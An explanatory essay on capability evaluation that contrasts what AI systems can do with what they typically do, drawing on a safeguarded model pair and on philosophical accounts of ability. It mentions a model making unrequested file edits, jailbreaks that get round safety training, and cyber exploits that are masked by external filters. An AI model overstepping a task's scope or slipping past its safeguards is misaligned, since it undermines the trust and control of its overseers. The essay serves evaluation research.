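# Inferring what an AI system can do from what it typically does

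## The question and the terms it needs

Capability evaluation is the practice of finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can and cannot do. Nearly all of its evidence is behaviour, such as the answers a system gives to test questions, the programs it writes and the requests it refuses. Evaluators therefore have to infer what a system can do from what it did. Behaviour is good evidence of ability, but it is not conclusive, because a system may be able to do something it never does in ordinary use, and it may reach a right answer without the ability that the answer seems to show.

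### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic supplied a clear case in September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presents them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos goes only to customers in the company's trusted access programs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, the two have the same weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to any input.

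Mythos and Fable behave very differently in cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Mythos, with all safeguards off, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos built a full exploit, a program that turns a flaw into control over the machine, in 222 of 410 runs. A customer who asks Fable for the same thing will usually get an answer from another model. A probe screens all of Fable's traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second filter, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. These filters fired consistently across all the cyber tests Anthropic ran, so Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them.

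Fable's weights could produce such exploits without further training if someone removed the filters. An observer who saw only Fable's transcripts might conclude that the model cannot write them, which is roughly right about the product on sale but false about the weights. The 222 exploits came from runs with the safeguards off, so they are evidence about the weights, whatever a particular Mythos customer may be allowed to do. This matters because Anthropic describes Mythos in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones.

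The safeguards may also lower Fable's results outside cybersecurity. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The gap is about two standard errors of the difference, which suggests a real effect but does not establish one. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, and adds that the tasks had no cyber content. Anthropic does not explain the gap where it discusses the benchmark in the system card. If the footnote's explanation is right, Fable's score understates what the weights can do even on ordinary engineering work.

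Most users would never notice any of this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of the previous pair, reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If Fable 5.1 is similar, a long record of everyday use would show little of the difference between it and Mythos.

### Two errors and what they cost

One error is to infer "cannot" from "does not", as the observer of Fable's transcripts did. The other is to infer "has the ability" from "succeeded". Mythos 5.1's score of 91.33% without tools on ArXivMath, a test made from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, could lead to this second error. The questions came from abstracts posted in June 2026, and the model's training data runs up to that month. Anthropic warns that the training data may include some of the abstracts and says it has not checked. A model that saw a result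 in training can reproduce it without doing the mathematics. The overlap may be tiny, and the model may have worked out almost all of its correct answers, but we can't tell from the score alone.

The harm each error does depends on who makes it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations considering an AI system use such tests to judge whether it can automate particular tasks. A buyer who tries a system for an afternoon with hasty instructions and sees it fail may wrongly conclude that it can't do the work and reject it. A buyer impressed by a demonstration may pay for a system that fails on the firm's own documents. Buyers also have a reason to care more about the product than about the underlying model. For example, a security firm that needs working exploits should not buy Fable 5.1, however capable its underlying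 model is.

For a safety evaluator, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. Mistaking "does not" for "cannot" may let a developer release a dangerous capability without protection, and the mistake may come to light only when somebody misuses it. False alarms are also a problem, and Anthropic concedes that Fable's filters will keep blocking some harmless requests. Even so, it is hard to avoid inferring inability from ordinary use. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research. Its top-ranked reason was that its own staff had used the model extensively in daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. This is better than most reasoning of the kind, because the users are experts with every motive to get the most out of the model, and Anthropic also cited its measurements of the pace of progress. METR, an organisation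 that tests AI systems independently, reached a compatible view after running a few tests. Still, daily work shows only what the model did with the instructions and tools that staff happened to give it.

A scientist wants to know what kind of thing the model is. When a model passes a test made to check whether children can track other people's beliefs, the scientist has to decide whether the model tracks beliefs or has learned some pattern in the wording of such tests. A wrong answer either way produces a false theory that other researchers may build on.

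### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is known as sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred such rounds. Many recent models first write out a long stretch of working in this way, and the operator can set how much of it they produce.

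Suppose only three tokens are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities without changing the model's weights. The leading token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches always choosing the highest-scoring token.

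A single answer is one draw from a large range of possible answers. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its runs, a tester who runs it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing only failures. Developers therefore usually report averages. Anthropic's standard figures for Fable and Mythos are means over five trials at the default sampling settings and the highest effort level.

### What changes behaviour, with and without changing the weights

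A model's prompt is the text it receives. In a commercial product, the prompt usually begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation and users often do not see. The system prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's chat website, the site's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

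A model by itself only produces text. To search the web or run a program, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the code that wraps around the model and controls how it is called. The scaffold builds the prompts, passes the model's commands to outside tools, feeds the results back and tracks the state of the work. The content filter is also software outside the weights. It inspects the exchange and blocks or diverts it, as with Fable, so it can mask an ability, hiding it without removing it.

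Carro and colleagues separate the identity of the system under test, including its architecture, parameters and version, from its operational context, which includes the access method, temperature, tools and computing budget. The operational context and the prompt format together make up the background conditions of a test. Under this division, Fable and Mythos are the same model under different conditions. The division is harder to apply if the system under test is the whole product, because the filter is then part of the system.

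Training does change the weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards, for instance to make it answer questions instead of continuing the text. Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes the model more likely to decline certain requests. The resulting refusals come from the weights, whereas Fable's filter acts from outside the model. Neither shows that the model is unable to do what it was asked. To find abilities that refusals may hide, developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated influence campaign.

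### Capability, typical behaviour, propensity and elicitation

A system's capability, or ability, is what it can do, whether or not it usually does it. Its typical behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, under its usual prompts, settings and safeguards. For example, the model that Fable and Mythos share can write browser exploits, but Fable does not write them in ordinary use.

Propensity is a system's tendency to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise. A propensity can lower a test score, so it is easy to mistake for a lack of capability. For example, FrontierCode, a test of 150 programming tasks, penalises any change to a file outside the scope of the task, even a correct or helpful one. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's score peaked at medium effort and fell when the model did more reasoning, even though the share of correctness checks it passed kept rising. The score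 fell because the model had a stronger tendency at higher effort to make small changes that nobody had asked for, such as an edit to a documentation page. An instruction to be brief reduced these edits.

Elicitation is the search for conditions, or for a small amount of training, under which a system performs a task as well as it can. The ExploitBench runs included a simple form of elicitation. In half of the runs, Mythos made one uninterrupted attempt within a limit of 300 turns. In the other half, whenever the model stopped early without a full exploit, the scaffold inserted a message telling it to keep trying. With these messages, the average number of stages completed rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. This suggests that the model sometimes stopped before reaching the limit of its ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best the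 system could have achieved. Nobody can observe this gap directly, because nobody knows the best possible performance. A tester who tries ten prompts cannot rule out that an eleventh would have done better.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language, which he called competence, from the use of that knowledge in actual situations, which he called performance. English speakers stumble over "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it breaks no rule of English grammar. With pencil and paper, most of them can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. The usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run out of short-term memory.

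In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should distinguish competence from performance. Van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to language models using a well-known test. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is away it is moved to a green one. Children taking the test have to say where he will look for it. A child may fail because she does not understand the wording of the question. A base model may fail because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it gives "blue" a higher probability than "green" as the next word. Its probabilities would then show a competence that is missing from its written answers. The comparison can also be unfair because human participants often get instructions and practice trials that the model does not.

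Both errors described earlier have a counterpart here. Van Duijn and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" to mean reading human-like qualities too readily into a model's output. They contrast it with what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias, the habit of dismissing a capacity because the model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way, or of holding models to standards that people would not meet either.

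The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on performance. It is useful only when it leads to a prediction. If the answer format caused a failure, the model should succeed with a different format, and if it does not, that explanation is much weaker. The distinction is also harder to apply to language models than to people. A speaker's short-term memory is separate from their knowledge of grammar, and pencil and paper can relieve its limits. With a language model, it is less clear which limits obstruct a competence and which are part of it. The amount of text a model can take in at once could be either.

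The first step is therefore to define "can", for people and then for models. That definition is needed to interpret a record of ordinary use, check its successes and failures, and see what changes when testers vary the conditions or train the model further. Estimates of capability and propensity depend on all of this work, and claims that a system cannot do something depend on it most.

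## What it takes for a person to be able to do something

Philosophers have argued about the word "can" for centuries, mostly because of free will. They want to know whether a person who did one thing could have done another. They disagree about what an ability is, so they also disagree about what would show that someone has an ability she never uses. One example is enough to test their accounts. Claire grew up in Lyon and has lived in London for thirty years. She is fluent in French but answers everyone in English, even her French relatives, who ask her questions in French.

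### Habit and ability

"Claire speaks French" can mean that she does speak it or that she is able to. If she knows French but doesn't use it, only the second meaning is true. "Claire doesn't speak French" is ambiguous in the same way, so a listener can move from a fact about her habits to a claim about her abilities without noticing.

Linguists call such sentences habitual or generic. They state a regularity, as in "Bears eat honey." Carlson's *Genericity* contrasts them with episodic sentences, such as "Some bears are eating some honey," whose truth depends on whether an event of some kind occurs. A course description at MIT OpenCourseWare classes both "Mary smokes after dinner" and "This machine crushes oranges" as generic. But the first is false unless Mary has smoked after a good many dinners, while the second can be true of a machine that has never been used.

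Linguists disagree about whether grammar distinguishes what a person habitually does from what they are disposed or able to do. *On events that express properties* uses a Spanish construction to argue that habitual readings and readings about dispositions or capacities come from different operators, which are elements in the structure of a sentence. Boneh (2019), in *Dispositions and characterizing sentences*, holds that dispositional readings are no different from simple habitual ones. If Boneh is right, a listener can tell only from context whether "she speaks French" means that she habitually speaks it or that she can.

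According to EBSCO's summary, *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle's 1949 book *The Concept of Mind* classed "know" and "clever" as disposition-words, which concern capacities and tendencies. In his view, saying that a sleeping man knows French does not add a fact about him like the colour of his eyes or his suit. Ryle also distinguished capacities from tendencies. Anyone who tends to do something can do it, but a person may have a capacity without any tendency to use it. Claire tends to answer in English, but she may speak fluent French or none.

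### Kinds of ability

In most of this literature, an ability is a power that connects an agent with an action. The taxonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) counts the power to speak French as an ability, but not the power to understand it, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. *Agency and Practical Abilities* (2017) attributes the difference to the will. People who know French can speak it at will, but they can only prevent themselves from understanding it, for instance by blocking their ears. When Claire's aunt asks her a question in French and Claire answers sensibly in English, Claire shows that she understood the question. Her answer is only indirect evidence that she can speak French, since many people who grew up hearing a language understand it but can't speak it.

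The most important distinction is between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, with a ball and a racquet, has both the general and the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she keeps only the general ability. A French speaker with laryngitis likewise keeps her general ability to speak French. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces a related division to J. L. Austin, who noticed that "can" sometimes means only that a person has the ability, sometimes only that she has the opportunity, and sometimes both. Kittle illustrates it with Ann Whittle's case of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair and watches a child drown. Ben can swim in one sense, but he cannot save the child, and nobody would blame him for failing to.

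Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow from wide ability. A narrow ability depends only on a person's internal constitution, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the person's surroundings. A French speaker under a general anaesthetic temporarily lacks the narrow ability to speak French but keeps the general ability. *Agency and Practical Abilities* disputes whether narrow ability is a kind of ability at all. Someone who can ride a bicycle and recite a poem will do both badly when she is blind drunk. When she sobers up, she has lost an impediment, and it seems wrong to say she has also regained a special ability for each task. If she needs a further ability to use an ability, she may also need another to use that one, which threatens a regress.

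Abilities also differ in range. An ability is "global" if a person can use it in many circumstances and "local" if she can use it in few, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kittle. If Claire could speak French only with her aunt, and only about food, she would have a very local ability. It would still be a general ability, because she would have it even when her aunt was away.

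Finally, *Agents' abilities* (Mele, 2003) distinguishes a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and the more reliable ability needed to promise it sensibly. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but no control over the result. The philosopher Anthony Kenny admitted that he could not spell "seize", because he guessed and was right only half the time. Claire has all three kinds of ability, so she could promise to give a toast in French at a wedding. A neighbour who has memorised one French sentence can say it intentionally, but he would be rash to promise the toast.

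### The conditional analysis

The oldest account defines ability by what a person would do if she wanted to. David Hume described liberty in 1748 as a power of acting or not acting according to the determinations of the will, and G. E. Moore gave the idea its modern form in 1912. In the version that philosophers now usually discuss:

S can A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

Moore's version of the analysis used "chose" instead of "tried". Later writers changed the verb because people do some things without first choosing to, and sometimes fail to do things they have chosen to do and are able to do. Trying is usually understood to mean intentionally doing whatever one thinks the action requires. The analysis gives the right answer for Claire, who would speak French if she tried, and for her neighbour, who would not.

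A missed putt shows that the condition is too demanding. A good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. She presumably had the ability, but it is false that she would have sunk the putt if she had tried, because she did try. The same would be true of Claire if she stumbled over a long French sentence one evening. A defender can reply that the analysis concerns only specific ability, which the golfer lacked at that moment, and that she keeps her general ability to sink such putts. This reply keeps the formula intact, but it doesn't explain general ability, which is what people normally ascribe to Claire.

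Keith Lehrer's 1968 example shows that the condition is also too weak. A man looking at a bowl of red sugar balls has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to choose one. It may still be true that he would take one if he chose to, in which case the analysis wrongly implies that he can. The same could be true of Claire. Suppose she spoke French mainly with her father, and since his death she has been unable even to try to begin a French sentence, although the words would come if she tried.

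One response is that the analysis covers only non-psychological ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ordinary notion of ability seems to include psychological ability too. *Agency and Practical Abilities* offers a better response, which treats grief and phobias as roadblocks. Someone who overcomes a roadblock can use her abilities again, but she has not acquired a new one. This seems right for the grieving Claire, who will not need French lessons when she recovers. If so, Lehrer's example threatens an account of specific ability far more than an account of general ability, which is the reverse of what the defender needed for the putt.

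### The act conditional analysis

Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan tried to rescue the conditional approach in *Agentive Modals* (2017). Their act conditional analysis makes two changes:

A person can do A if and only if some action B is practically available to them and they would do A if they tried to do B.

The first change is that the person may try to do something other than A. Claire might freeze if she tried to "speak French" in front of an audience, but speak it easily if she tried to tell her aunt about her day. The second change is that B must be practically available, which typically means that S could reasonably choose B, given the aim of doing A or of not doing it. This requirement deals with Lehrer's example. If the man is so phobic that nobody can entertain the thought of his trying to take a sweet, then taking one is not practically available to him,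 and the analysis correctly implies that he cannot take one.

Kittle replies that people can have phobias without knowing it. The man might deliberate calmly, reasonably conclude that he should take a sweet, and still be unable to try. The grieving Claire might decide to answer her aunt in French without knowing that she will be unable to start. In both cases the action is practically available and the conditional is true, so the analysis is wrong again.

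Kittle thinks that no extra condition can repair an analysis of this type. In these accounts, to try is to act, under a description that leaves open whether one succeeds, so trying is not a separate mental event that comes before the action. Asking whether a person can try is therefore asking the original question about ability again. If the extra condition fails to capture what it is to be able to try, there will be more counterexamples. If it does capture this, it is already an account of being able to act, and the conditional adds nothing. An earlier repair by Roderick Chisholm failed to capture it, because he required only that nothing causally guarantee that the person does not try. Kittle imagines Kasumi, who has a 0.01% chance of receiving a phone call to say that she has won a car. No call comes. Nothing guaranteed that she would not accept the prize, and she would have secured it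 had she tried, so she meets Chisholm's conditions even though accepting it was never in her power.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan say that they are not trying to reduce ability to something else. Kittle does not think this helps, and his dilemma is hard to answer if the account is meant as a definition. But a circular account can still be a useful guide to evidence, because it directs attention to whether the person had some way of doing the thing and could have tried it.

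The 2017 paper ascribes a general ability to someone who meets the analysis in enough normal situations. Kittle objects that it is hard to say which situations are normal for a task like memorising a shuffled pack of cards, if Mary can do it only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music. Speakers also sometimes want to know about abnormal situations, as when an army lieutenant asks whether a bridge will hold a company marching in step. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions must determine which circumstances count. For example, a court that needs an interpreter and a cousin planning a dinner may both ask whether Claire can speak French, but have different circumstances in mind.

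Kittle's last objection is that English speakers ascribe abilities to things that cannot try. A lift is able to carry three thousand pounds, and an asteroid is able to cause a mass extinction. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan suggest that somebody else may do the trying, such as the operator who loads the lift, but perhaps nobody could make the asteroid strike.

### Possibility accounts

A different tradition, which comes from logic and linguistics, starts from the thought that what a person can do is what it is possible for her to do. David Lewis sketched such an account in 1976, and Angelika Kratzer developed one in detail for the word "can". Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. In the notation that Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, takes from Kratzer, f(w) is the set of worlds that share certain facts with the actual world w:

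"S can A" is true at w if and only if S does A in at least one world w′ in f(w).

Context determines which facts the worlds have to share. If a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, she can ride a bicycle given her training and her legs, but not given the theft. Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allowed it, unlike an ape's, but that he couldn't in the sense that he had never learned it. Claire can speak French given her upbringing, but she can't if the facts also include her firm resolve to use English tonight. The account explains how two people can agree on every fact about Claire while one says she can speak French and the other says she can't. Sceptics accept this as a theory of how people talk, but they doubt that Claire's abilities depend on what other people are interested in.

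Luck is a greater problem. If the actual world is among the worlds in f(w), the account implies that anyone who does something can do it. Kenny objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. In his more damaging example, a person drawing from a pack of cards he cannot see is able to pick a card that is either red or black, but he isn't able to pick a red one or a black one on request. The possibility account rules this out. If he can pick a red or black card, there is a permitted world in which he picks one. The card in that world is either red or black, so either he can pick a red card or he can pick a black one. Claire's neighbour is in the same position with French nouns, since he is able to choose either the right article or the wrong one but is not able to choose the right one.

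One repair, which Mark Brown proposed in 1988, replaces the single world with a set of worlds. The person then has to succeed throughout some set of situations, so a single fluke no longer counts. Santorio keeps the simple account and adds a presupposition, a condition that the sentence takes for granted. In any permitted world where S does A, some state of S must be causally sufficient for A, given suitable background circumstances. He models an expert darts player with two equations:

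M = I and T = min(C, M)

In favourable circumstances, an expert dart thrower's intention to throw is enough for her to hit the target. If a gust of wind makes her miss, she is no less able. A beginner's intention is not enough, even when the dart happens to hit, because the beginner's movement depends on more than the intention. Claire is like the expert, because in a quiet room her intention to speak French is enough for her to speak it.

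The same device handles the card example, because no state of the person drawing is sufficient for a red card, but his intention to draw is sufficient for a card of one colour or the other. Santorio's account also does not mention trying or agency, so it covers steel that is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons.

### Dispositions, masks and finks

Other philosophers kept the link between ability and trying but gave up the conditional, drawing on work on dispositions such as fragility. Two kinds of example count against the natural view that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. In the first, a crystal glass packed with styrofoam is still fragile, although the packing, which philosophers call a mask, would stop it breaking. In the second, a glass that would turn to steel just before any blow landed is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Whatever would remove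 the disposition at the critical moment is called a fink. A fink can also add a disposition, as with a dead electrical wire that would become live as soon as a conductor touched it.

Abilities seem to behave the same way. A colleague who talks over Claire whenever she starts a French sentence masks her ability. A panic that would erase her French the moment she tried to use it would be a fink. In both cases she has the ability now, even though she would not speak French if she tried.

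Michael Fara therefore proposed in 2008 that a person has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances. His earlier *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions* explained dispositions through habitual sentences. An object is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property in virtue of which it breaks when struck, and Fara treats "it breaks when struck" as a habitual sentence, not a conditional. On this account, Claire's ability to speak French depends on whether "she speaks French when she tries to" is true. Like the sentence about the machine and the oranges, it can be true even if it has never been tested.

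Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* explains how this approach handles the earlier counterexamples. The wind that carries a golfer's ball away is a mask. Lehrer's case is a reverse fink, because the man lacks the ability but would gain it together with the ability to try. That description fits a patient in a coma, who would move her arm if she tried but cannot try. It fits the grieving Claire less well, because she never loses her French. On Fara's definition, she seems to keep the ability. Whether that is a fault in the definition depends on whether the question was about general or specific ability.

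Randolph Clarke made this point in 2009. If something would stop a person from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to her, then in an ordinary sense she is unable to act, whatever capacity she has. In Clarke's words, "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". A dispositionalist can answer that the person lacks only the specific ability and that the theory was about the general one. That answer is consistent, but it means the theory doesn't cover the sense of "can" that matters to somebody who needs Claire to speak French this evening.

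Vetter makes a different objection, that people exercise many abilities without trying to. A cyclist who nearly falls on a wet road makes a series of skilled movements with no time to intend any of them, and Claire may count under her breath in French without noticing. Some abilities even fail when a person tries. A brilliant poet may sit at her desk for days and write nothing, then have a poem come to her while she is washing up. Fara allows for indirect trying, such as trying to fall asleep by doing long division in his head. But if trying includes anything that helps to bring the action about, then a person who cannot swim can try to swim by taking lessons. Vetter concludes that a definition of trying loose enough to include the poet would also count people as having abilities they do not have.

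Vetter also considers a version that doesn't mention trying, which goes back to Ryle. Ryle wrote that part of knowing how to do things such as talk grammatically, fish or play chess is that people who do them "tend to perform them well". On this view, an ability is a disposition to do something successfully when one does it at all. This gives the right answer for Claire, but it is probably too generous to her neighbour. The situations in which he is most likely to hold a conversation in French are ones in which he has learned it, and in those he would do it tolerably well.

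### The success view

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, combines the two main traditions. From the conditional analysis she takes the link to the person's motives, and from the possibility accounts the idea of looking across many possible situations. In simplified form, S has the ability to A if and only if

(situations in which S intends to A and does A) / (situations in which S intends to A) ≥ t,

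where both counts run over the relevant possible situations and t is a threshold.

On this measure, the missed putt is one failure among many successes, and the hopeless darts player falls far below any sensible threshold. The measure also handles Kenny's cards. In a pack of 52 with 26 red cards, a person who intends to draw a red card succeeds half the time, while one who intends to draw a red or black card always succeeds. With a threshold of, say, 90%, a person has the ability to draw a red or black card but not the ability to draw a red one. Because the measure is a proportion, it also allows one person to be better at something than another, which a simple conditional does not.

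The threshold has to vary with the task. As *Agency and Practical Abilities* observes, a basketball player who makes 40% of her three-point shots is outstanding, while one who makes only 60% of her free throws is very poor. The choice of relevant situations matters as much. Claire has a general ability to speak French if she succeeds often enough across many rooms, moods and companions. She may still not have the specific ability, which depends on how often she succeeds in situations that share all the details of this evening, including the colleague who talks over her. A mask can therefore lower her success rate in the second set of situations while hardly affecting it in the first.

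Lehrer's example is still a problem. The grieving Claire speaks French in every situation where she intends to, but she may never be able to form the intention. If none of the relevant situations contains the intention, the proportion is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Jaster adds what she calls an existential requirement to deal with such impeded intentions. The poet at the sink is also a problem, because she writes her best work when she does not intend to write, and so is anyone whose skill fails when she thinks about it.

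### What thirty years of English answers show

Suppose Claire has had ten thousand conversations in London and used no French in any of them. This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that she doesn't usually speak French there. What we can infer about her ability to speak it depends on other facts.

Under the conditional analysis, what the ten thousand conversations show depends on whether Claire ever tried to speak French. If she never did, they are not direct evidence of what would have happened if she had. If she tried a hundred times and failed each time, they are strong evidence that she can't. Her motives matter too. If her aunt once fell ill in front of a French doctor who knew no English, and Claire desperately wanted to explain but stuck to English, that conversation is stronger evidence that she can't speak French than a thousand chats about the weather. Under the act conditional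 analysis, it also matters whether any way of speaking French was open to her. Grief may have kept her from trying even with the doctor.

On possibility accounts, as Santorio points out, someone who is unable to do a thing does not do it. Claire's record is therefore what one would expect if she knew no French, but also what one would expect if she knew French and preferred English. To decide between these explanations, an observer has to say which facts the question holds fixed and then find out whether any of them rules out her speaking French. Her resolve to speak English rules it out only if the question holds that resolve fixed.

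A dispositional theorist would look for the basis of the ability and for anything that might mask it. Claire's childhood in Lyon is good evidence of the basis, and her apt replies to French questions show that at least part of it has survived. If she still doesn't speak French after the colleague who talks over her has left and her grief has passed, a mask is less likely. Finks are harder to detect, because the attempt that would reveal the ability also removes it.

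On the success view, only situations in which a person intends to speak French count as evidence of whether she can. A conversation without French is not in itself a failure, and a record of ten thousand of them may contain no situation in which she intended to speak it. A fair sample of occasions on which she does intend to, in the circumstances the question is about, would help. Even twenty would do more to settle the question than another thirty years of English, unless French is one of those skills she loses when she tries to use them.

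## What "can" means when it is said of a model

It is easy to imagine Claire trying to speak French, but much less clear what it would mean for a language model to try. An account of ability that depends on trying therefore needs adjustment before it applies to models. Harding and Sharadin work out such an adjustment in detail in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They address general ability and borrow from the philosophy of human ability without assuming that models are agents.

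### Three requirements

Suppose a tester asks a model once for 23 + 34 and concludes that the model can add if it answers 57 and can't otherwise. Harding and Sharadin use a naive procedure like this to show what an account of model ability needs.

Saying that a model can do something implies that it does it reliably, because a single right answer may be luck. Consider a hypothetical program called UNIFORM, which picks each token at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability, whatever the input. UNIFORM could produce any text a language model could, including correct answers, but almost no claim about what it is able to do is true.

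An account of "can" also has to separate a model's competence from its performance. Worked examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, often raise a model's scores. Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, produce answers it otherwise refuses to give. On one set of abstract puzzles, splitting the text into tokens differently improved the results. The weights are the same in all these cases, and Harding and Sharadin think the ability is the same too.

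*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to measure part of this difference. It divides a task into steps and defines a model's capability on a step X as

Cap(X; a) = P(the model succeeds at X, given that the tester puts the earlier steps in state a).

"Natural" capability is a model's success rate when the tester gives no help. "Intrinsic" capability is the rate when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps, and "resilience" is the rate when the tester supplies false ones. Suppose a model correctly averages the figures in a chart 40% of the time unaided and 90% when given the right figures. Most of its unaided failures therefore come from misreading the chart. The 90% is closer to its competence at averaging, but it still measures performance under one prompt and one group of settings.

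Finally, success must not be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. People can succeed by coincidence too. A man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries by looking for cracks will do well as long as the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones.

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who test models work with a definition that meets only the first two requirements. They call it the orthodox analysis:

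A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X.

This account is related to the possibility accounts of Lewis and Kratzer. It requires more than one success, but a model can have the ability even if it fails under one prompt. However, the phrase "some background conditions" is too permissive. Those conditions could include a prompt that contains the answer, so any model that can copy text would count as able to prove every theorem whose proof the tester can paste in.

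A definition from engineering has a similar gap. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This rightly keeps testers from concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed one item, when the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that extracts the answer. But refusals can form a pattern as stable as mistakes do, and memorised answers can produce a stable pattern of success. The definition works well enough for finding weak areas that new training data might improve, but as a definition of ability, it comes too close to describing what the model typically does on tests.

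### The conditional analysis of model abilities

To meet the third requirement, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X across suitable questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

An output that satisfies the "if" clause is an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A model that fails to carry a digit and gives the wrong total has still attempted the sum. We can judge explanations of an output by what they predict. If the model was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, whereas if it was following the instruction to output 57, the answer should stay the same.

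A tester following this account runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and calculates the success rate for the rest. Suppose a model gets 1,000 requests for a phishing email, refuses 950 and writes 50 emails, of which 45 are convincing. It succeeds on 4.5% of requests and 90% of attempts. The 4.5% is roughly the success rate a user of the product would see, and the 90% is closer to what the model can do.

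The account also explains why different prompting methods help. Worked examples help partly by specifying the task, which makes the model more likely to attempt it. Step-by-step reasoning barely changes how often the model attempts the task, but makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

UNIFORM's outputs don't depend on its inputs, so none of them is an attempt. If we read the definition as an ordinary if-then statement, the "if" clause is never true of UNIFORM, so the statement is never false and UNIFORM has every ability. A success rate doesn't help, because it is 0 divided by 0, as it was for the grieving Claire. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution when a model attempts a task on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest looking for evidence inside the model in such cases. A firmer fix would be to add Jaster's existential requirement, so that the model must make a reasonable number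 of attempts.

### When every answer is possible

UNIFORM is an extreme case of something true of all language models. At any temperature above zero, the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, a model therefore has some chance of producing any text that fits within its length limit. The facts about Claire might rule out every situation in which she gives a speech in Finnish, but the facts about such a model don't rule out any of these texts. The simplest possibility account would therefore imply that every such model can write any such text.

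With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has one chance in 10^100 of producing a particular sentence of twenty tokens. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which examines how training with automatically checked answers affects reasoning, sets two thresholds to handle such small probabilities. If the probability that a model solves a problem is below a tiny bound ε, success counts as practically impossible. If it is above a higher bound δ, the model counts as reliably able to solve the problem, rather than lucky. Problems between the bounds are at the frontier of what the model is learning, and its results on them vary a great deal.

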